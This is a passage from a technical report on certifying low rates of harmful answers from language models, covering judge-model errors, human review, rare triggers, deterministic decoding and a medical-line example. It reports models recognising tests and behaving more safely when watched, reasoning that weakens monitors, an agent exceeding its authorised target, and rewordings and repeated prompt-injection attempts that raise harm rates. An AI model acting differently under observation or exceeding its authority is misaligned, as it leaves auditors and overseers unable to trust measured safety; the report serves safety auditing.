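| Replaying conversations | The new model's users resemble the old model's | Real traffic after three releases |

Replaying is the only one of the four methods that its developers have checked against what users later did, but it is the least able to forecast rare behaviour. Fitting a line through the worst queries can forecast the rarest behaviour, but its largest errors are a factor of 1,000 or more, and its forecasts were wrong in the same direction for all eleven models in the outside test. Estimating the time to unsafe sampling has a formal guarantee, but only for the average prompt. For a limit as low as 1 in 100,000, none of the four can replace collecting the 300,000 clean answers.

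Forecasts are more useful for deciding what to do next. A forecast that exceeds the limit is a good reason to delay a release and search harder, even if it might be wrong. Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the queries that users send. The operator of the medical line could open it to a small group of patients, forecast the worst harm probability among the next 10,000 questions, and compare the forecast with the worst probability found among those questions before admitting more patients. Each forecast would then extrapolate by a factor of about ten, and the operator would discover a bad forecast while a nurse could still check every answer.

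## Errors that more samples do not remove

A larger sample narrows the interval around the rate that a test measures, but that rate may differ from the rate of harm in use. The judge may mislabel answers, the model may behave differently because it recognises a test, and users may send queries that the test did not cover. Drawing more answers does not reduce these errors.

### When false alarms outnumber harm

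Suppose an auditor tests a million responses from the medical line and the true rate of dangerous doses is 1 in 100,000, so about 10 responses are dangerous. A judge model that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses adds about 1,000 false alarms. If it catches 80% of the dangerous responses, it flags about 1,008, of which 8 are dangerous. If the auditor counted every flagged response as dangerous, the reported rate would be about 1 in 1,000, which is about a hundred times too high. Testing ten million responses would give the same wrong rate with a narrower interval.

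Missed cases make a model look safer than it is. If the judge catches 80% of harm, n answers without a flag show only that 0.8 × p is below 3/n. The bound on p is therefore 3.75/n, a quarter higher than the rule of three gives, and the medical line needs 375,000 unflagged answers instead of 300,000. But the judge in this example would falsely flag about 375 of that many answers even if the model were perfectly safe.

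The standard correction comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The share of all answers that it flags is

f = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p),

and solving for the true rate gives

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

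Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The auditor has to estimate those rates from answers that people have also labelled.

For rare harm, the correction is right on average but nearly useless. In the example, it subtracts a false-alarm rate of 0.001 from a flagged share of 0.001008. The number of flags varies by about 32 by chance, so the corrected estimate is 10 dangerous responses per million, give or take 40. The estimate falls below zero if the auditor's figure for the false-alarm rate is 1% too high, and more than doubles if it is 1% too low. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 1% would take about 10 million human-labelled harmless answers.

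*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, applies the same correction to a classifier that wrongly flagged 3 of 94 cases (3.2%). When the share of flagged cases is below this false-positive rate, the study sets the corrected rate to zero. In a safety audit, a zero obtained this way would mean only that any harmful outputs were too rare to distinguish from false alarms.

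A valid test exists for certifying a limit with an imperfect judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit L on the harm rate into a limit on the flagged share, L′ = a + (s − a)L, where s is the judge's sensitivity and a its false-alarm rate. They then lower it to allow for chance. At 95% confidence, the model passes if its flagged share is below

L′ − 1.645 × √[L′(1 − L′)/n + L² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − L)² a(1 − a)/m₀].

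Here n is the number of answers the judge labels, and people label m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless answers to measure the judge's accuracy. The paper's example uses a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. At the medical line's limit, the test stays valid but barely distinguishes good models from bad ones. With a million judged answers and 100,000 human-labelled harmless ones, a model exactly at the limit would pass 5% of the time, and a model that never gave a dangerous dose would pass about 6% of the time.

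### Budgeting human review

Using the judge as a filter and having people check everything it flags works much better. False alarms then take up time but no longer distort the count, so the auditor only has to allow for misses.

Suppose pharmacists confirm 300 dangerous answers, collected from earlier searches and from steered models, and the judge flags 240 of them. With 97.5% confidence, it catches at least 75% of answers like these. The judge then screens 492,000 randomly drawn answers and flags roughly 490, and the pharmacists find no dangerous dose among them. The harm rate is then below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, which allows a 2.5% chance of error in the sensitivity estimate and 2.5% in the count. At a minute per answer, the pharmacists spend about 8 hours checking the flags and 5 hours confirming the 300 cases, compared with 5,000 hours to judge 300,000 answers by hand.

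That saving depends on the 300 cases resembling the live model's dangerous answers. If the live model mostly confuses drug names, and the judge catches only 20% of those mistakes, the same clean result supports only a bound of 3.7 in 100,000. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged answers is a partial check. Reviewing 3,000 takes 50 hours and, if all are clean, shows that the judge misses harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged answers. That would expose a badly broken judge, but confirming the limit without trusting the judge would take about 300,000 reviews. The pharmacists can improve their chances of finding missed harm by reviewing more answers about doses and more with scores just under the judge's cut-off. If they use that sample to estimate a rate, they have to reweight it.

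The best use of human labels depends on the auditor's method. For the Rogan-Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot, then dividing the labels between harmful and harmless answers so that the interval is as narrow as possible. In the example above, their variance formula gives a split of roughly 8,000 harmless answers for every harmful one, because the false-alarm rate contributes most of the error. When people check every flag, the calculation no longer includes that rate, and the auditor needs confirmed harmful answers instead.

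A judge's error rates can also change with the model it is judging. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured J, defined as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin flip. When one judge marked answers to biology questions, J was 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B's. Correcting one model's results with error rates measured on another can be worse than applying no correction, and in one of Fiedler's comparisons it identified the wrong model as better with high confidence. An auditor therefore has to measure the judge's error rates again when the model changes.

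### How reliable safety judges are

Three studies checked their judge models against human labels. *SARSteer* (2025) tested models that accept audio, *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) varied the tense and language of requests, and *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that accept images.

| Study | Answers compared | Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Harmful answers missed |
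|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 13% | 13% |
| *Structured Visual Narratives*, harmless prompts only | 1,435 | 23.4% | 42.2% |

(*Safe in the Future* prints lower figures, 3.7% and 9.6%, because it divides the errors by all 270 answers. The rates in the table follow from its other results.)

All three false-alarm rates are more than a hundred times the 1 in 1,000 assumed above. In *SARSteer*, all 43 false alarms were answers that refused and then explained the danger or suggested something safer. When harm is uncommon, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. In the image study, the judges flagged 352 answers to harmless prompts, about 7.8 times as many as people considered harmful. Based on the study's error rates, only about 26 of those flags were correct.

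Judges do better in some settings. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five judge models matched the human majority on whether an answer was harmful in 89.6% of 500 cases, and most disagreements were about borderline severity. But *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harm such as violence. A dangerous dose looks much more like unsafe advice in a regulated field, so the medical line's operator shouldn't rely on accuracy figures from tests about weapons.

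The harshest results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected 6,642 answers that a widely used judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged during attacks on four open models. People considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, even though the labelling rules counted partial help and useless instructions as harm. On a balanced subset, four other judges were, on average, only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. The study left out every answer that StrongREJECT had passed, including most plain refusals, so it tested those four judges on difficult cases and can't show how much harm StrongREJECT misses.

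Angell and colleagues used the same judge to compare greedy and repeated sampling, so its false alarms may have inflated their figures too.

Adding more judges does little to correct labelling errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. When all the other judges had mislabelled an answer, one judge labelled it correctly only 17% of the time, so a majority vote would often repeat the mistake. Human labels are the only reliable way to detect these shared errors.

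Williams and colleagues used the same judge before and after release, so a forecast could match the later rate even if the judge missed half the harm both times. Their accuracy figures show that they can predict what the judge will flag, but the evidence for how well those flags reflect actual harm comes from their separate validation of the judge. Outside auditors also often cannot see the model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the judge, the average error in their forecasts for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

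### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters to an audit if the model then behaves differently, because the harm rate in testing will differ from the harm rate in deployment.

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer when it recognises a test, and otherwise gives one 1 time in 10,000. If it recognises 99% of test queries and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, its harm rate is 1 in a million in the test and 9.5 in 100,000 in use. A test of 300,000 answers would find no harmful ones 74% of the time, although the real rate is more than nine times the medical line's limit. Only the 3,000 or so answers to unrecognised tests provide evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks a query is real.

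The two recognition rates in this example are close to those Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2. They gave whole transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also used monitors to search the model's original reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test, and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer.

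| Transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in scoring) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

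The first column shows what the model can work out when asked, which may be more than it considers while answering. Many of these judgements were based on obvious cues such as exam-style questions, and some of the real conversations it classed as tests were school assignments. The replayed conversations had also come from GPT-5.2 itself. Before a release, a new model has to continue conversations that its predecessor wrote, and the difference in style might reveal that it is being tested.

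In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found evidence that such differences matter. They showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. If one transcript of each kind were picked at random, a model would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The newest model from each closed-source company did best. All the models tended to see transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and this tendency remained after another model had rewritten the last nine messages.

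A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, but Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which suppressing or strengthening internal signals of test awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour. Test awareness usually makes the measured harm rate too low, but the rate can be too high if the model misbehaves because it believes that a simulated action has no consequences.

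Developers' reports suggest that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that this is becoming harder to detect. In 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. It also reported that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested, which the model did not always put into words. According to remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions*, Anthropic found internal signs of this awareness in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, even where the model had written nothing about it. Counting explicit mentions therefore gives only a lower bound on how often a model suspects it is being tested.

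Anthropic decided not to publish full results from three families of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had recognised them so often (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a test OpenAI built after a security incident, Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor. It warns, however, that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It also says that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which makes a monitor that reads the reasoning less informative.

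A model may do less harm when it recognises that it is being tested. An auditor can look for this effect by comparing harm rates on tests that a detector flags as tests with rates on similar tests that it doesn't flag. With access to the weights, the auditor can also suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and see whether harm increases. Replaying real traffic with realistic tool responses removes many of the cues that reveal a test. A capable model might also misbehave on purpose, but so rarely that an audit of ordinary size would probably miss it.

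### Rare triggers and rare draws

Suppose model A gives a dangerous answer to any question one time in a million. Model B always gives a dangerous answer when a question mentions one particular pair of drugs, and is otherwise safe. If one question in a million mentions the pair, both models have a harm rate of one in a million. If a news story then raises that share to one in a thousand, model A's harm rate stays the same and model B's rises a thousandfold, because model B's rate equals the share of questions that mention the pair.

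No practical test can find some triggers. The Alignment Research Center describes a family of functions in which half never produce the rare event and half produce it on exactly one input, with no practical way to tell the two kinds apart. If there are enough possible inputs, a random test of any feasible size would almost certainly not find the event in either kind.

A trigger can also be a condition that many queries share. Suppose the medical line's drug database fails on one day in 100, and the model then guesses doses. An auditor who collects 300,000 clean answers on a single day has sampled only one day, and there was a 99% chance that the database would be working that day. Showing with 95% confidence that the database fails on fewer than 1 day in 100 would take about 300 randomly chosen days without a failure. Testing the model with the database switched off is much quicker.

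Random tests understate the risk when a trigger is less common in the test than in later use, and overstate it when more common. If a failed query keeps failing when repeated, the auditor can change one part of it at a time to find the trigger. The auditor can reduce the error by testing each suspected trigger separately and reporting a harm rate for each, so that the operator can recalculate the overall rate when the mix of queries changes.

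A request that very rarely produces a harmful answer can produce one often when it is reworded. For one harmful request, Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer was about 9 in 10 million. For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, they estimated 19%. An auditor who tested only the original wording would have greatly underestimated the risk for a user who happened to choose that rewording.

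### Users who adapt

Users who reword a refused question move away from the input distribution that the auditor tested. They may also share a wording that works, making it more common. If one question in 10,000 to the medical line used a wording with a harm probability of 19%, those questions alone would produce 1.9 dangerous answers per 100,000 questions, nearly twice the limit.

This error usually makes the measured rate too low. Testing with a fixed list of known attacks doesn't remove it, because developers can train against the list. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half of its fixed attack prompts from an attacker model that it had kept out of training. It also used attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns, and counted the model as passing only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

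The number of attempts an attacker can make matters even for a model with a high average score. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and an 88% chance within 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

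An operator can detect users adapting their questions by tracking how often they rephrase after a refusal and by comparing recent questions with the logs used in the audit. Limiting repeated attempts and promptly adding new wordings to the test both reduce the risk. The auditor should still report both the harm rate for ordinary traffic and the chance that a determined user gets a harmful response within a stated number of attempts.

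## What it takes to make a model's output repeatable

For a model's output to be repeatable, the decoder has to choose tokens by a fixed rule, either greedy decoding or sampling with a fixed seed. The computation also has to produce exactly the same probabilities every time. On most shared servers it doesn't, so setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer to the same request. Anthropic tells developers who used that setting for determinism on its earlier models that it "never guaranteed identical outputs".

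### Greedy decoding and seeds

Greedy decoding and seeded sampling react differently to small changes in the probabilities. In the refund example, looking up the order has a probability of 63.7% and the next most likely action has 20.2%. No rounding error could close that gap, so greedy decoding always looks up the order. Under seeded sampling, the agent looks up the order if the random number is below 0.637. If a rounding difference moves that boundary by 0.00001, the same seed leads to a different action once in 100,000 draws. When the top two tokens are almost tied, greedy decoding is more fragile, because any change in which one ranks first changes the choice.

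The risk of divergence grows with the length of the answer. If the boundaries shift by a total of 1 in 10,000 at each token, a seeded answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 10% chance of diverging from the original.

Fixing the seed and greedy decoding also affect harm differently. Suppose each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer under sampling. If the operator fixes the seed permanently, the average harm rate stays the same, but each query gets the same answer every time, so on average one of the 10,000 will always get a harmful answer. Greedy decoding would give all 10,000 a harmless answer if the most probable tokens lead to one. An operator who wants varied answers can use a new seed for each request and log it for later investigation.

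An auditor shouldn't reuse one seed across a whole test. With the sampling method described at the start of the report, every answer would then use the same random number for its first token. If that number never selects an unlikely opening, none of the 300,000 answers will contain one. The rule of three also wouldn't apply, because the answers wouldn't be independent.

The server also has to attach the seed to the right request. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ties the random numbers to each request instead of to its place in the queue, so a request keeps its own sequence when other requests finish and its place changes.

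### Why temperature 0 still varies

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) demonstrates this with eight numbers that should add up to zero but produced 102 different totals when shuffled.

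Repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU) gives identical results every time, and so does running a whole model on exactly the same set of requests. Thinking Machines found that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's many cores finish, a common explanation for varying answers, isn't the main cause.

The set of requests a server handles changes from one run to the next. To save time, the server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, use the fastest method for the batch's size. Suppose a kernel runs on two cores and has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With one request, it splits the sum between the cores and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there is enough work to keep both cores busy without splitting any sum, so each core calculates whole sums as ((a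 + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in their last digits.

Other users' traffic determines the size of the batch in which a request is processed, so the same request can get slightly different probabilities at different times of day. The text of other users' requests does not affect the calculation.

These differences rarely change a token, but they can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, such as 40.001% and 39.999%, and the rest of the answer then changes too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again under load. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

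### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Most of the variety therefore arose after that token.

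The researchers then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

The experiment counted different texts, so it doesn't show how often a split affects safety. Larsen's results at temperature 0, described earlier, suggest that some splits do. On an ordinary server, a query's harm probability at temperature 0 can therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1, so a single greedy test answer may not show whether the query can produce harm.

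Repeating a request may not help if the auditor does it when the server is quiet. With no other traffic, the server processes each request alone, so 300 repetitions could return the same harmless text 300 times. Those repetitions test only one batch size, and the answer could differ when the server is busy. An auditor who tests a service at temperature 0 without batch-invariant kernels should spread the tests over the range of loads users will encounter.

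### What identical arithmetic costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the size of the batch. In Thinking Machines' own test, generating 1,000 short answers with a small model took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel brought this down to 42 seconds.

In January 2026, Gond and colleagues measured how much deterministic mode slows down SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models. In that mode, SGLang processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second, depending on the workload. Every request in a batch has to use the same kernels, so one request that requires determinism slows down the others. With 11 requests running at once, the server produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode, but only 415 when one of the requests required determinism.

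Their remedy, LLM-42, generates tokens with the fast kernels and checks them afterwards:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens as usual but doesn't release them.
2. The same model processes those tokens again in a single pass of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order.
3. If the second pass chooses the same tokens, the server releases them. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the second pass's choice at that point and continues from there.

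Checking is fast because the model can process many known tokens at once, whereas it has to generate new ones one at a time. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2% below normal mode. When every request required determinism, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other.

LLM-42 lets customers choose determinism for individual requests. This is convenient for an audit, but if the auditor's requests use the option and the users' requests don't, users may get answers that the auditor never saw. The certificate must then cover only requests that use the option.

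In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported that batch-invariant kernels reduced throughput by up to 74% on three large models. Their system, CoRun, uses ordinary kernels instead. It processes each prompt alone, then generates answers in batches of a fixed size, such as 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch of fixed size, so other traffic doesn't affect the result. In one test with 32 requests, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun.

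Across all the workloads tested, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than the batch-invariant method's. CoRun works best when the server is busy. With a single active request, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the fixed size exceeded 64, because nearly all the work went into dummy tokens. An audit that generates 300,000 answers would keep the batches full, so CoRun suits it better than a quiet chat service.

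The test of whether CoRun's output repeats used 32 prompts per model and at most 8 tokens per answer. In the Feynman experiment, the outputs first differed at token 103, so matching text in such short answers would be weak evidence of repeatability. But the test also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly, which can reveal numerical differences long before the text changes.

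### Testing the deterministic modes

Other things besides batch size vary on a server. In *Vosti* (September 2026), Qin, Du and colleagues defined deterministic inference for the whole system. With the same model, hardware and software, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state (which includes the seed) must get bit-for-bit identical scores for every possible token at every position.

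They tested SGLang and vLLM, another popular open-source server, by changing four things:

- the size and order of the batch;
- how the server divided a long prompt into chunks;
- whether the model had generated the preceding text itself or received it as part of the prompt;
- whether the server reused stored calculations from an earlier request that began the same way.

The table shows how many of 784 comparisons matched exactly. FA3 and Triton are two versions of the attention kernel.

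| Server and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

Three of the four deterministic configurations worked perfectly for Llama, but none did for Gemma. An operator therefore can't rely on the name of a mode, or on a test with a different model. Most mismatches in scores wouldn't change the chosen token, so users would see fewer differences than the table shows.

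The third kind of variation matters in incident investigations. To reproduce the fifth reply in a logged conversation, an investigator normally supplies the first four replies as part of the prompt, although the model originally generated them token by token. In SGLang's deterministic mode with Triton, only 3 of 384 comparisons of this kind matched for Llama.

Outputs from Vosti, the server that Qin and colleagues built, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Vosti uses fixed kernels and reuses stored calculations only when the preceding tokens are identical. It comes with a computer-checked proof in two parts, one for the software that schedules requests and one for the kernels. Nearly 65,000 lines of proof cover about 14,000 lines of scheduling and model code. The proof depends on the compiler and the GPU working as described.

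Vosti generated answers 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it read prompts more slowly. In a simulated session with agents, it was slower than the default modes of both vLLM and SGLang, and slower than SGLang's deterministic modes.

The guarantees of Vosti and CoRun each hold only for one fixed configuration. If the operator changes the GPU type, kernels or number format, the model may choose a different token when the top candidates are nearly tied. An auditor who relied on repeatability has to test again after such a change.

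Qin and colleagues also point out that determinism doesn't imply correctness, since a server that always returned zeros would meet their definition. A server that always recommended the same dangerous dose would also meet it.

### What customers can obtain

Customers of the newest closed models often can't choose greedy decoding. Since Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic's interface has returned an error if a developer sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three for its current top models.

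An error at least alerts the auditor to the problem, but OpenRouter silently ignores the same settings for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7. Google says the settings are deprecated and that its latest Gemini models ignore them. An old request can therefore remain valid but lose the controls its developer expected, as Vincent Schmalbach notes in a post about Google's change.

The evidence on OpenAI's models comes from users on its developer forum and concerns the GPT-5 series. According to an error message quoted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. A user in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* reports that some later models accept temperature and top-p when the developer turns reasoning off. Users in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* report that OpenAI has deprecated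 the seed in its older interface and doesn't offer one in the newer Responses interface. An auditor of a GPT-6 model should check these settings with trial requests.

Even if a closed service accepts a seed, the provider controls the batches, kernels and hardware. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed usually can't remove the variation these cause. A customer who needs repeatable text therefore needs both a temperature setting and a commitment from the provider about the computation.

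Operators who run open-weight models themselves have much more control. They can use greedy decoding or set a seed, turn on a deterministic mode in vLLM or SGLang, and repeat the comparisons from the Vosti study on their own model and hardware.

A small service could use an even simpler method and process requests one at a time. Gond and colleagues reject this because it wastes so much of a busy server's capacity, but the medical line answers only 200,000 questions a year, or about 23 an hour. If each answer takes 20 seconds, a single machine would be busy about 13% of the time, although patients might have to wait at peak hours. The 300,000 test answers would take about 69 days on one machine, or about a week on ten identical ones.

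The operator would also have to turn off the reuse of stored calculations, keep the chunk size fixed and freeze the drug database. The prompt has to stay the same too. If the service adds today's date to the model's instructions, the prompt changes every day, and the same question can get a different answer even if the server is deterministic.

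## Whether high-stakes deployments should be required to decode deterministically

An operator that controls its own servers can make a model's output repeatable, though the model then runs more slowly. A regulator could therefore require services such as the medical line to return the same text whenever they receive the same request. Either a fixed seed or greedy decoding would satisfy this rule. Most of the argument is about greedy decoding, because it also stops the model from drawing unlikely tokens.

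### The case for a requirement

Suppose the medical line offers patients 500 ready-made questions to click on. Under deterministic decoding, a pharmacist can read the 500 answers once, and every patient who clicks on a question gets the answer the pharmacist approved. Under sampling, the approved answer is one of many that the model might give. Showing that the chance of a harmful answer is below 1 in 100,000 for each question would take 300,000 harmless answers per question, or 150 million in all.

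Repeatable output also helps after an incident, because an investigator who can reproduce a mistake can trace its cause and confirm that a repair works.

Asking again gains nothing, because a deterministic service that refused a query once will refuse it every time.

Greedy decoding also keeps users from seeing harmful answers that begin with an unlikely token. In the comparison described at the start of the report, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmless answer under greedy decoding to nearly all the requests that drew a harmful one under repeated sampling.

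Another argument for requiring deterministic decoding is fairness. If a model helps to decide benefit claims, two people who submit identical claims should get the same decision, but with sampling, one might be approved and the other refused.

All of these arguments are strongest when inputs repeat exactly. For the 500 ready-made questions, though, the operator can more cheaply store the approved answers and return them without running the model. The requirement to decode deterministically is therefore justified only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks on questions that nobody has reviewed.

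### Rewording the question

Greedy decoding fixes the answer to each question, but which question arrives is a matter of chance, so certifying the medical line's limit still takes about 300,000 answers without a failure to independently drawn questions. Patients who type their own questions rarely use the exact words the auditor tested.

An experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how much wording can matter. They asked another model, Grok-3, to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to get around a refusal. They then used importance sampling to estimate each version's harm probability. The table gives their results for two randomly chosen requests, one about demeaning someone because of their gender and one about spreading xenophobia.

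| Request | Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning someone | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| Demeaning someone | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| Demeaning someone | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9 in 10 million | 19% |
| Spreading xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| Spreading xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

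In the first row, rewording raised the estimate by a factor of 300 million. The exact factor means little, because nobody can check an estimate of 5 in a trillion by ordinary sampling, and the worst of 25 rewordings will always look worse than a typical one. But the effect also appeared in ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues took 100 of the requests and sampled 100 answers to each original and to its worst rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61%. It rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

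This experiment measured sampled answers, so it doesn't directly test greedy decoding, and parts of it favour greedy decoding. At a harm probability of 1.5 in 1,000, refusals still dominate, so greedy decoding would probably refuse both versions of the first request. Angell and colleagues say that many of the shifts would be invisible under greedy decoding. At a harm probability of 45%, however, the greedy answer could easily be harmful, and then everyone who used that wording would get it every time. The experiment didn't run the rewordings with greedy decoding, so it is unknown how many would produce a harmful answer.

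More direct evidence comes from Joshi and colleagues, who tested 17 models on four language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They reworded the questions in three ways that should not have changed the right answers. Under greedy decoding, Claude's accuracy on the reworded questions was 79% to 82% of its accuracy on the originals, depending on the task. The tasks don't test safety, but the results show that a model can give repeatable answers and still be unreliable when a user phrases the question differently.

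### When greedy decoding lowers harm and when it raises it

Let g(x) be 1 if the greedy answer to query x is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let p(x) be the query's harm probability under sampling. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding changes the harm rate by

average of [g(x) − p(x)] over the input distribution.

A query contributes −p(x) if its greedy answer is harmless, usually a small reduction in expected harmful answers, and 1 − p(x) if its greedy answer is harmful, which can be a large increase. The table shows this calculation for two imaginary versions of the medical line, each answering 200,000 questions a year.

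| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that can go wrong | All 200,000 | 100 |
| Harm probability of each under sampling | 1 in 10,000 | 40% |
| Greedy answer to those questions | Harmless | Harmful |
| Dangerous answers a year, sampling | 20 | 40 |
| Dangerous answers a year, greedy | 0 | 100 |

In version B, the greedy answer is harmful even though most sampled answers are harmless. This can happen because greedy decoding compares single tokens rather than whole answers. Suppose two harmless opening tokens have a probability of 30% each and one harmful opening token has 40%. Most sampled answers are then harmless, but greedy decoding always picks the harmful opening because it is the most likely token.

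Queries like this occur with real models. Of the 20 answers to one request for harmful instructions in Larsen's study, 8 complied fully, 9 gave partial help and 3 were refusals. Joshi and colleagues also found that a model's greedy chain of reasoning was often less probable than other chains it produced under sampling.

Published averages don't show which version is more typical, since Broadwater's and Larsen's results on temperature, described earlier, conflict. An operator can find out which version its own model resembles by testing it on the same random sample of questions under both settings. Greedy decoding is an easy improvement for a model like version A, but legally requiring it for a model like version B would more than double the number of dangerous answers.

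### The same mistake everywhere

Under deterministic decoding, every copy of a model makes the same mistake on the same input. A service that decodes deterministically and one that samples can therefore have the same average harm rate but cause very different amounts of harm in a bad year.

Suppose the medical line's 200,000 questions a year come in 2,000 groups of 100 identical ones, perhaps because patients click on suggested questions that change with the news. Under sampling, each answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. Under greedy decoding, all 100 patients in a group get the same answer, and 1 group in 100,000 gets a dangerous one. Both methods average two dangerous answers a year.

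| | Sampling | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Years with no dangerous answer | 14% | 98% |
| Years with more than 10 | About 1 in 120,000 | 2% |

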